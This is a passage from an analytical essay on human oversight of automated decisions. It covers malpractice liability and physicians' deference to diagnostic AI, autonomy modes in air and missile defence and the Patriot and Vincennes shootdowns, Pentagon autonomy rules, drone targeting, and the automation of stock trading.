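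A regulator could also license unaided skill separately, so that a physician who had lost it could work with the software but not sign reserved decisions. Aviation similarly sets separate limits for different skills. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments, which is more mentally demanding, is six months. In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues, like Sánchez, want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, which would be a first step toward such licensing.

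Testing one person by their ordinary results is slow, however. To detect a drop like the Polish one in a single doctor, by the usual statistical standards, a regulator would need about 800 unaided examinations before and another 800 after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A test on recorded cases would be quicker but would miss some of what doctors do with a real patient. Strict testing could also leave too few people qualified to sign, and employers would then press for an exemption.

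These remedies do little about a shrinking profession, because people train for work that employers will pay them to do. An insurer whose doctors sign denials in seconds, as Cigna's reportedly did, needs very few doctors. If a rule requires only a signature, employers have little reason to employ enough skilled people to sustain the profession, even if everyone who remains passes the test.

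## Liability that pushes professionals to follow the machine

Even a physician with the skill to correct a machine may be afraid to do it. If she overrides its diagnosis and is wrong, the patient can sue her and show the court that the machine was right. A law that requires a physician to decide doesn't remove that risk, so she might formally make the decision but follow the machine to protect herself.

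The patient would sue for negligence and would have to prove that the physician owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach injured him. She breached it if her care fell below the standard expected of a competent physician. A bad outcome alone does not prove a breach, because competent physicians have bad outcomes too. With AI, a court might have to decide whether she should have used the machine and whether she should have followed its answer.

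### How a better tool becomes compulsory

A court can judge a professional by custom, meaning what most members of the profession do. Once most radiologists use a program to check scans, a radiologist who doesn't use it falls below the standard. Before then, custom protects radiologists who don't use it, and early adopters take the legal risk if something goes wrong. American courts used to let physicians rely heavily on custom, including the custom of their own area, so a country doctor didn't have to match a city hospital. That protection has weakened. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) reports that by 2009 courts in almost half of the states judged physicians by what a reasonable physician would do instead of what most physicians do.

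A reasonable physician might take a precaution that most of her colleagues neglect. The best-known case on this point concerns a tugboat, the T.J. Hooper, which sailed the Atlantic coast in 1928 without a working radio and missed the storm warnings. Coastal shippers did not generally carry radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand wrote that "courts must in the end say what is required." He ruled that going without a radio was negligent because a suitable one was cheap and a whole trade could be too slow to adopt new devices.

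In a 1947 case, Carroll Towing, Hand put similar reasoning into what lawyers now call the Hand formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a diagnostic tool costs $100 a case and lowers the error rate from 5% to 2%, and each error does $200,000 of harm. Expected harm falls from $10,000 a case to $4,000, so the tool prevents $6,000 of expected harm for $100. Under the formula, a hospital that refused to buy it would be negligent. The same would be true if only one error in 50 caused an injury of that size, because the tool would still prevent $120 of expected harm per case, which is more than it costs.

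Courts have made medical tools compulsory before. In 1910 a court in Washington State declined to treat failure to take an x-ray as clear negligence, after testimony that physicians used x-rays only out of extreme care. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to x-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a negligence claim. In 1974 Washington's Supreme Court went further and held that an eye doctor should have given a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test, although the profession considered it unnecessary at that age. Other courts did not follow that decision directly.

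Courts can also adopt a tool too early. Initial studies suggested that electronically monitoring babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths and brain damage. Later studies undermined this, but according to Froomkin and his co-authors, malpractice verdicts based on the older view continued.

### From a better machine to missing physicians

Froomkin and colleagues, two law professors and a computer scientist, ask what would happen if a machine became measurably better than physicians at some kind of diagnosis. They mostly have radiology in mind, where a specialist reads the scan and another physician treats the patient.

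They expect the machine to become the standard of care, through a cost-benefit test in some states and through medical custom in the rest. This could happen faster than with most medical inventions because a hospital can send its scans to a program running anywhere, while a new surgical device may need training and carry unknown risks. At first the standard might be a machine and a physician together, if the pair did better than the machine alone. Once the machine alone did as well as the pair, the law would no longer require the physician.

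Departing from the machine would then be legally risky. A physician who followed it would meet the professional standard even when it was wrong, unless its answer was so absurd that any reasonable physician would have noticed. A physician who overrode it would have to defend a judgment that was, on average, less reliable. Pilots already face a similar risk, since a court may infer negligence if they switch off the autopilot in a crisis.

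Hospitals would initially pay for both the machine and the physician, which costs more than either alone. To save money, they would give each physician more cases to check. Suppose a radiologist who used to read 50 scans a day now has to approve 200. She has a quarter of the time for each, but Froomkin and colleagues think her liability would probably stay the same. They use Madeleine Elish's term for such a person, a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A patient can't sue the machine because it has no legal identity. The patient might be able to sue its supplier, but the law on this is complicated, and the physician who signed is easier to find.

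They predict that eventually physicians will rebel, the cost of insuring them will offset part of the savings, or the machine will become so reliable that hospitals remove the physicians. Fewer students would then train for the specialty. Early evidence was mixed. A survey of Canadian medical students found that fear of AI put many off radiology, but in 2017–18 the share of US applicants choosing diagnostic radiology was the highest since 2010.

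The last step worries Froomkin and colleagues most. Physicians supply much of the data that developers use to train and test the machine, typically by marking which scans show a tumour. If a manufacturer invents a sharper scanner, a radiologist can probably read the new images straight away, while the machine needs a new set of marked examples. Developers could have the old machine mark them, but only by scanning the same patients on both the old and new scanners, which for x-rays and CT means extra radiation. The problem gets worse if the machine also chooses treatments. If it always recommends a certain drug for a certain cancer, nobody will collect new evidence on whether radiotherapy would have worked better.

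Froomkin and colleagues claim only that nobody could be confident the machine was still good or still improving, not that it must get worse. Their argument assumes that machines need many examples marked by experts, which may be less true of newer systems such as language models. But somebody still has to check their answers, as physicians did when researchers tested a language model on emergency patients in Boston.

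### A standard that includes the physician

Their remedy is to define the standard of care as a machine plus meaningful review by a physician. A hospital that used the machine alone would be negligent, however accurate the machine was. This would create a reservation rule through malpractice law, although it would reserve only a role in the decision. They admit that "meaningful" is vague and would let courts define it case by case.

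They prefer this to a rule that would make overriding the machine negligent only in extreme cases. They think such a rule would encourage too many bad overrides, even though it would protect physicians who disagree with the machine. Under their proposal, a patient could still argue that a particular override was unreasonable, but couldn't win merely by showing that the physician had departed from the machine.

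The obvious objection to the special rule is that it preserves a more expensive and possibly worse decision. Suppose the machine alone has a 2% error rate, review costs $150 a case, and the physician's overrides raise the error rate to 2.5%. Review then adds $1,000 of expected harm, for a total cost of $1,150 a case. If review instead lowered the error rate to 1.5%, it would prevent $1,000 of expected harm for $150, and the ordinary cost-benefit test would already require it. The special rule therefore matters mainly when review isn't worth its cost for the patient being treated.

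Froomkin and colleagues accept that the remedy would be expensive and might leave some people unable to afford care. They defend it as a way to protect future patients, who need somebody to notice when the machine is wrong. But an override helps train the machine only if the physician was right, so physicians would make fewer useful corrections as machines improved.

It might be cheaper to pay experts to check the machine without involving them in every case. In the example, 100,000 cases a year would cost $115 million, enough to pay almost 290 radiologists the 2015 median salary of about $400,000. Froomkin and colleagues see some appeal in a corps of such experts, funded by a tax on the machines, but warn that it would be hard to decide its size and recruit good people. A corps might solve the data problem, but it would leave individual diagnoses to the machine. Anyone who wants physicians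 to make those decisions for other reasons would still need a rule requiring it.

### Whether being better creates a duty

English law gives less support to the prediction that courts will make the use of a superior machine compulsory. Under the Bolam case of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. The Bolitho case of 1997 made clear that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a machine's better average record doesn't by itself oblige a doctor to use or follow it. On her account, doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI.

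Berz thinks such a duty should arise only if regulators have approved the tool, a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance in England) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave its answer.

She argues in part that a machine that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued. The patient would have to show that the machine's advantage mattered in his case, with this doctor. This is a good defence for an outstanding specialist but little help to a doctor who is average or worse. Courts measure doctors against a competent member of the profession, not against their own usual performance.

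She also argues that nobody can weigh costs and benefits properly if the software is too opaque for its risks to be estimated. (English courts treat Hand's formula as at most a way to describe their reasoning.) Her argument seems too strong, because a good trial could show that errors fall from 5% to 2% even if nobody knew how the software worked. Doctors prescribe drugs on a similar basis. Berz replies that drug regulators have clear standards of safety and effectiveness, while the standards for medical AI are underdeveloped. If so, better testing would answer much of the objection, but it would not fully answer her concern for patients with rare conditions and others for whom the software may do worse than it does on average.

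In the long run, Berz may be closer to Froomkin and colleagues than she first appears. Once her conditions are met, she expects doctors to use the tool by default and to explain themselves if they don't, and "mere unease" would not be a good enough explanation. Her conditions would slow the move to default use and give NICE much of the control over it, but a doctor who rejected an endorsed tool's recommendation would still have to explain more than one who followed it.

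However, Berz thinks a doctor could also be negligent for accepting an AI tool's answer that contradicted the patient's history or test results, or for using the tool on a kind of patient it wasn't designed for. This gives doctors a legal reason to keep examining patients and to read the file before signing.

### What mock jurors think

American scholars have also predicted that the law would discourage physicians from following AI. They reason that courts favour standard care, so a physician who departs from it risks liability whether or not AI advised it.

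*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested these predictions on potential jurors. In March 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed answers from the 1,356 who passed the checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI system that recommended a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

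Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and analysed answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and have no lay jury to decide negligence. The table gives the average ratings, and higher numbers mean less risk of liability.

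| AI's advice and physician's choice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

In all four groups, physicians who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose got lower ratings than those who accepted it. But rejecting that advice also meant departing from ordinary practice. Comparing only physicians who gave the standard dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, US adults rated these physicians 1.2 points lower if the AI had advised something else. In 2023 the gap was 0.4 points. It was 0.3 points among German adults, and among German physicians it could have been due to chance.

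A physician who gives ordinary treatment can look less reasonable to a juror just because a machine disagreed with her. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, participants in 2020 judged physicians who accepted it slightly more favorably than those who refused it, and participants in the later samples judged the two about the same. These results don't support the fear that following unusual AI advice is especially risky.

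Tobia and colleagues had expected the pressure to accept AI advice to grow as AI became more common. In the US surveys, the penalty for rejecting standard advice instead fell from 1.9 points to 0.7, but two surveys can't establish a trend, and their participants may have differed. Neither experiment varied how accurate the AI was, so they don't show how jurors would treat a physician who overrode a machine known to outperform her. Participants also rated reasonableness on their own, without hearing experts from both sides or having to reach a verdict.

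Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a more recent study, published in March 2026, in which researchers asked 282 mock jurors directly whether a radiologist had failed in her duty. She had missed bleeding in a patient's brain after an AI had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. Nearly 75% of the jurors found a breach of duty when she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after seeing the result.

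The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so jurors seem to give credit for visible care. This gives hospitals a legal reason to adopt blind reading, although just over half of the jurors still found against the more careful radiologist. In earlier work with the same case, the researchers found that jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. Telling jurors the AI's error rate also reduced blame.

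### When agreeing is safer than being right

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." How much this distorts a decision depends on how much riskier it is to wrongly override the machine than to wrongly follow it.

Suppose a patient who was harmed would win 75% of the time if the physician had wrongly overridden the machine, but only 25% of the time if she had wrongly followed it. Let q be the probability, in her judgment, that the machine is wrong about this patient. Following it gives her a 0.25q chance of losing a lawsuit, and overriding it gives her a 0.75(1 − q) chance. Overriding is legally safer only if

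0.25q > 0.75(1 − q)

which means that q must be greater than 75%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful and her own answer is the only alternative, the patient is better off with an override as soon as q passes 50%. When she is between 50% and 75% sure that the machine is wrong, she can protect either the patient or herself.

This assumes her confidence is justified, and it often isn't. In the diagnostic studies where AI clearly outperformed clinicians, fewer than half of the clinicians' overrides were right. Fear of a lawsuit might have prevented some of the wrong ones, so the same pressure could make diagnoses more accurate while leaving less of the decision to the physician. That pressure would most harm physicians who can tell when the machine is wrong, unless juries learn to recognise them.

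Physicians could face pressure to follow a machine long before a court declares it the standard of care. According to Penn State, most malpractice cases settle out of court, and those that don't can take years. Hospitals and insurers therefore have to guess what a jury would do. Froomkin and colleagues expect insurers to be reluctant to let physicians overrule a machine with a better record. An insurer could restrict such decisions in its terms of coverage.

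## Air and missile defence, where seconds decide

The crew of a warship under missile attack may have less than a minute to decide, and sometimes no time at all, whereas a physician who doubts the software can usually spend longer on the file.

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the water, where the curve of the Earth hides them from the ship's radar until they are close. The distance in kilometres at which the radar can first see one is about

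d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5, d is about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 90 seconds. At three times the speed of sound it takes about 27.

The crew can't use all of that time to decide. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to detect and identify the missile. Suppose also that the crew want to hit it 9 kilometres away, to leave time for a second shot, and that their interceptor takes 10 seconds to get there.

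| Seconds | Missile at 300 metres a second | Missile at three times the speed of sound |
|---|---|---|
| From the radar horizon to the ship | 93 | 27 |
| Less the missile's last 9 kilometres | 30 | 9 |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 10 | 10 |
| Less detection and identification | 10 | 10 |
| Left for a person to decide | 43 | None |

A trained officer can approve a shot in 43 seconds, but if four missiles arrive together, she has about 11 seconds for each. The crew could get 11 seconds to decide on the faster missile by waiting to hit it 3 kilometres away, but they would then have no second chance to hit it.

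More distant sensors would also help. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres could in principle detect the slower missile 400 kilometres away, more than 20 minutes before it arrived. The shortage of time depends partly on what equipment a navy buys and where it places it.

The machine's advantage in medicine and parole was that it got more cases right, but in missile defence it is mainly speed, because a correct decision doesn't save the ship if it comes too late.

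### Who decides in each mode

Three American systems show how armed forces have dealt with this. Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Patriot is an Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Phalanx, a ship's last defence, is a fast-firing gun with its own radar. Details differ between versions, but each system has slower and faster modes.

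| System | In a slower mode | In the fastest mode | What the operator can still do in the fastest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | The computer tracks and ranks threats, and the crew order each launch | The computer launches at anything that fits rules the crew entered beforehand | Stop an engagement or block all firing |
| Patriot | The computer recommends a target, and the operator approves the launch | The computer launches at whatever it has classed as a threat | Order it to hold fire |
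| Phalanx | The gun finds and tracks a target, and the operator gives the order to fire | The gun finds, tracks and fires by itself, then checks whether it hit | Order it to stop |

In the slower modes, a human must approve each shot (in the loop). In the fastest, the system fires unless a human stops it (on the loop), which is little protection if the human has no time to act. Phalanx works at a range of roughly 2 kilometres, which the slower missile crosses in about seven seconds and the faster one in two. An operator who needs five seconds to notice a mistake could prevent some wrong shots at slow targets but none at fast ones.

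The important human decision therefore comes earlier, when the commander or an officer acting for the commander chooses the mode. Aegis crews can also write different rules for different threats. They might allow automatic fire at very fast, low objects from one direction but make every decision about aircraft themselves.

The officer's choice of rule can matter more than any single shot, because it applies to everything that later fits the rule. But the officer chooses without knowing what will fit, like a legislature that sets the acceptable risk for parole and leaves a formula to apply it. Human judgment still changes outcomes, but nobody considers the particular aircraft before the machine fires.

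### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. In a third case, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and its pilot bombed the battery's radar. Fox News reported that Patriots also appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two of the 11 engagements therefore hit friendly aircraft, which matches the 18% rate that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

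That rate is a share of Patriot's engagements, not of the allied aircraft it saw. Suppose 20,000 allied flights came within reach of the batteries and the system classed 99.99% of them correctly. It would still make two mistakes, and with only nine enemy missiles to shoot at, those two would be 18% of its engagements. Automatic fire is therefore much riskier when many friendly aircraft are flying, even if the system is no less accurate.

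The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, investigated and still judged Patriot a "substantial success". But according to SpaceNews, it also found that the systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor identification equipment and the lack of any way to combine Patriot's radar data with that from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that the board was puzzled nobody had properly fixed it.

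Giving the operators a bigger role might not have been enough. The screen shows the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so an operator who sees a missile icon has little to check it against. A British military inquiry found that the computer had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the classification and fired.

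In the F/A-18 case, the human decision seems to have been about the battery's settings. Its computer was reportedly in automatic mode but couldn't fire because the crew had left the launchers on standby. After a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the computer fired, though the officer hadn't ordered a shot.

The operators were also out of practice at tracking aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied". If the Army had just switched off the automatic mode, it would have left the decision to operators it had not prepared to make it.

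### The USS Vincennes

In the Patriot cases, the computer misidentified what it detected. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system was working, and its recorded data showed an airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending toward them, as an attacking fighter might.

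The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The Navy's inquiry concluded that the crew, under stress, had fitted the data to the attack they expected. The displays made this mistake easier to make, because the crew had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

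Although Aegis's measurements were correct, it might still have made the wrong decision in automatic mode, depending on the rules the crew had entered. The airliner had not answered the ship's radio warnings, so a rule to fire at any aircraft that ignored warnings and kept approaching would also have destroyed it. The computer might have been more useful as a check on the humans. An alarm that sounded when someone reported a climbing aircraft as descending would have alerted the crew to their mistake and left the decision with the captain.

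### What Directive 3000.09 exempts

The Pentagon's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves open what is appropriate. It is a reservation rule only in a weak sense, because it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, the categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode is therefore autonomous, while a sophisticated AI system that only recommends targets is not.

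Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The deputy defence secretary can waive this in urgent cases. Some defensive systems don't need the review at all, if they meet these conditions:

- An operator supervises the system and can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- It defends an installation or vehicle with people in it, against attacks that leave little time or involve too many targets at once.
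- It selects and engages only "materiel" targets, which means equipment and not people.

Another exemption covers the defence of drones and uncrewed ships that the military has deployed on operations.

The exemption was narrower in the Department of Defense's 2012 version, which covered only manned sites and weapons on board manned platforms, and explicitly ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 text also covers weapons located away from the site they defend, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles. A crew's need to save their own lives is a strong reason to let a machine fire without approval, but it doesn't apply to an uncrewed boat.

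The equipment-only limit protects people less than it seems to. An aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with people aboard, so the limit would not have ruled out any of the shootdowns in 1988 and 2003.

The directive may change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Just Security described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text.

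### Whether the exception has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that air defence has quietly changed what people accept as human control. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. This left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", since they had little to do until they had to judge what a very fast machine was doing.

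At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, and Bode and Watts think this has created an unspoken norm that a reduced role for human operators is appropriate. They worry that this norm will undermine attempts to write a stricter standard into international law. They say control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choice.

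One reply is that missile defence is a limited exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that a single standard for every autonomous weapon may be inadequate, because milder human control could be enough for certain defensive systems and for weapons in very limited environments. According to an article in War on the Rocks, having a human in the loop sometimes works less well than having none, as in ships' self-defence.

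The reply is persuasive for a gun that fires at a missile over empty sea. The target has nobody in it, its speed identifies it, and waiting could kill the ship's crew. Bode and Watts's third condition would be hard to meet there, since nobody would have time to question the machine's choice, but few navies would leave a ship undefended for that reason. However, armies and navies also use these systems where the reply is much weaker. The Vincennes was near a civilian air route, and the Patriots operated beneath many allied aircraft.

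Even a justified exception can become a precedent for something else, as Bode and Watts fear, and there is some evidence of this. When the Pentagon announced in 2023 that it would field thousands of cheap drones, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said it had worked on weapon autonomy "for decades, from Aegis destroyers to ship- and ground-based Phalanx defense systems" (DefenseScoop, 2023). She also said that the new drones were not synonymous with autonomous weapons. The wider exemption of 2023 also supports the concern about precedent. But the Pentagon still requires a senior review for autonomous weapons outside the exemptions, and an unstated norm is hard to test for.

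### Drone swarms

Drones are much slower than missiles, but there can be far more of them. Suppose a base detects 40 drones 5 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres a second. They will arrive in 100 seconds, which gives an operator 2.5 seconds for each. This case fits the original exception well, because the drones carry nobody and the defenders may die if they wait. Falling debris and mistaken identity remain dangers.

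The people who approve these defences are now under pressure to move quickly too. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, and to finish legal reviews of such weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo did not change the rules on when troops may use these systems. Faster reviews could save lives at a base already under attack. But if nobody has time to judge each shot, the legal review is one of the few points at which people can still judge the weapon, and a hurried review leaves less room for that judgement.

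### From defence to attack

The case for autonomous attack rests instead on staffing and jamming. In Ukraine, drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. One small attack drone can need three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who approves the strike. Most drones also depend on a constant link to their operator, which the enemy can jam. A drone that found its own target would avoid both problems.

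The lack of time to decide may excuse an automatic gun on a ship from needing human approval, but not a drone that picks its own truck, because a truck parked behind the front will often still be there a minute later. Supporters of such drones would need to argue that saving labour or getting past jamming justifies giving up human approval. That may convince an army that is short of soldiers, but it is a new argument, since neither reason depends on a lack of time.

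It is unclear how far this has gone. The CSIS analysis says nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The firmer finding is that more limited functions, such as target-recognition software, are already routine in Ukraine.

Guided interceptors could make the next step easier. If an operator selects an enemy drone and software steers an interceptor into it, the directive counts the interceptor as semi-autonomous because a human chose the target. Similar software can steer an attack drone into a vehicle or a soldier. The human choice disappears only if the drone also selects the target, and an outsider could not easily tell from the wreckage whether it had.

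This makes it especially hard to know whether machines already select people as targets. Anews notes in its account of the November 2026 Geneva arms talks that public information doesn't always show how much humans were involved in a particular attack. The sources on Ukraine show that autonomy is spreading to attacks. They don't show that machines there regularly choose human targets by themselves, though an autonomous drone that attacked only vehicles would still kill the people in them.

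American plans also anticipate more autonomy in attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and the official's reply could both be true, since the passage on autonomy is in a chapter about the future.

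The Army has since told its staff to speed up work on autonomous artillery and similar weapons so that units have them by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for such weapons is due to start work by October 2027. Congress may add limits. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved rules that emphasise human judgment, but *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

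The directive also has a gap that matters more for attack than for defence. Software may find, track and prioritise targets and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets to engage. A commander's approval is the main thing that separates it from an autonomous weapon. If the software proposes hundreds of targets a day, a commander could approve them about as quickly as Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials, and the weapon would still be exempt from the senior review. The CSIS analysis recommends that the directive cover targeting software explicitly, but its definition would still apply only to software that can select and engage targets without an operator.

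Commanders who no longer judge each target have to rely on people who test the weapon beforehand and monitor it in use. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's AI weapons and tools. Officials on three of the 10 projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system, though some of the projects were at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorized posts.

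## Markets where human traders and underwriters were displaced without any mandate

Machines took over most stock trading and much of the work of approving mortgages and car loans, although no law ordered people out of these jobs. A slow stock trade doesn't endanger lives, unlike a delay on a warship, where the crew may have to let a machine fire to survive. Because no law reserved these decisions for people either, these markets show how far competition can push people out when little restrains it.

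### The trading floor

Each stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) used to have a specialist, a dealer who worked at a post on the trading floor. The specialist announced the best prices at which investors could buy and sell the stock, matched their orders, and sometimes traded with his own money when nobody else would. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, is what an investor loses by buying a share and immediately selling it. Specialists earned their living from the spread, as did market makers who did similar work elsewhere.

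A pension fund that wanted 30,000 shares of IBM might hire a floor broker to stand at the IBM post and buy a few at a time, so as not to push up the price. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) uses this example to explain what software replaced. A program could split up the order and time the pieces for much less than a broker charged. The paper reports that algorithms went from almost no US trading volume to about a third of it in roughly ten years.

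Speed also made the specialist's job cheaper to do by machine. A dealer who offers shares at $45.90 is bound by that price until he changes it, and if good news arrives before he does, a faster trader will buy from him at too low a price. He needs a wide spread to cover these losses. A program can withdraw the offer almost immediately, so it can quote a narrower spread. By early 2003, the clerks at the specialists' posts were typing from the opening bell to the close and could barely keep up.

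The floor's business then shrank quickly, according to figures in the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a review by the SEC, the US stock market regulator.

| NYSE-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trading done on the NYSE | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| Average time the NYSE took to fill a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
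| Shares traded per day on all markets | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The NYSE traded its stocks mainly by hand until October 2006, when it began giving traders fully automated access to its quotes. By 2009 it was losing business as one of several electronic exchanges, so its falling market share reflects more than competition between machines and humans.

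The law did play a part. An older rule had restricted other markets from filling an order at a worse price than the best quote on the floor, even if a trader had to wait for a person to honour that quote. The rule sheltered slow human quotes from faster rivals, though it didn't reserve quoting for humans, since machines could quote prices too. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which ended the protection for manual quotes. Nearly everyone who commented on the old protection had thought it seriously outdated. The SEC considers the change an important reason the NYSE automated.

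Some of Chicago's trading pits, where people shouted and signalled orders, lasted longer. CME Group closed most of its futures pits in July 2015, when they handled about 1% of its futures trading.

### Whether investors gained

Spreads narrowed as algorithmic trading grew, but they might have narrowed anyway. To test whether algorithms were the cause, Hendershott and colleagues studied the NYSE's 2003 introduction of software that automatically published the best prices, which specialists had been entering by hand. The exchange switched six large stocks on January 29, more than 200 others over the next two months, and the rest on May 27. This let the researchers compare stocks that had switched with those still waiting, using a sample of 1,082 stocks.

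The faster quotes attracted algorithms, and electronic messages about the most active stocks rose by about half. For the largest companies, the cost of a trade, measured as half the spread investors actually paid, fell by 0.17 basis points (hundredths of a percent). On 30,000 shares at $45.90, the average price of a large stock in the data, that saves about $23 out of roughly $505. The saving is small for one order but considerable across a market that trades billions of shares a day. Smaller stocks showed no significant effect, perhaps because most of them switched to the faster quotes on the last date, which left little to compare.

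They were surprised to find that whoever supplied the quotes also earned more per trade afterwards. They suggest that few firms had good algorithms at first, so those that did could keep some of the benefit. The specialists were still working throughout, executing most trades by hand, so the experiment shows that faster information and more algorithms made trading cheaper, but not that investors gained from the specialists' departure.

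### When speed stops helping anyone else

Later gains in speed are harder to justify. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), describes a contest between firms that trade nearly the same thing in two places. If the price of a stock index future moves in Chicago, a fund in New York that holds the same stocks is briefly mispriced, and the first firm to trade on the difference takes the profit. *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, by Romero (2015), reports that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. Competition hadn't made the opportunities rarer or less profitable, so firms were spending more to win much the same profits. One company built a $300 million cable between the two cities to save a few milliseconds.

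Each firm's spending can make sense even though the total is wasteful. Suppose two firms split $100 million a year in such profits, and a faster connection costs $30 million a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and keeps $70 million instead of $50 million, while the other gets nothing. So both firms buy it and keep $20 million each, and investors gain nothing from the $60 million the firms spend.

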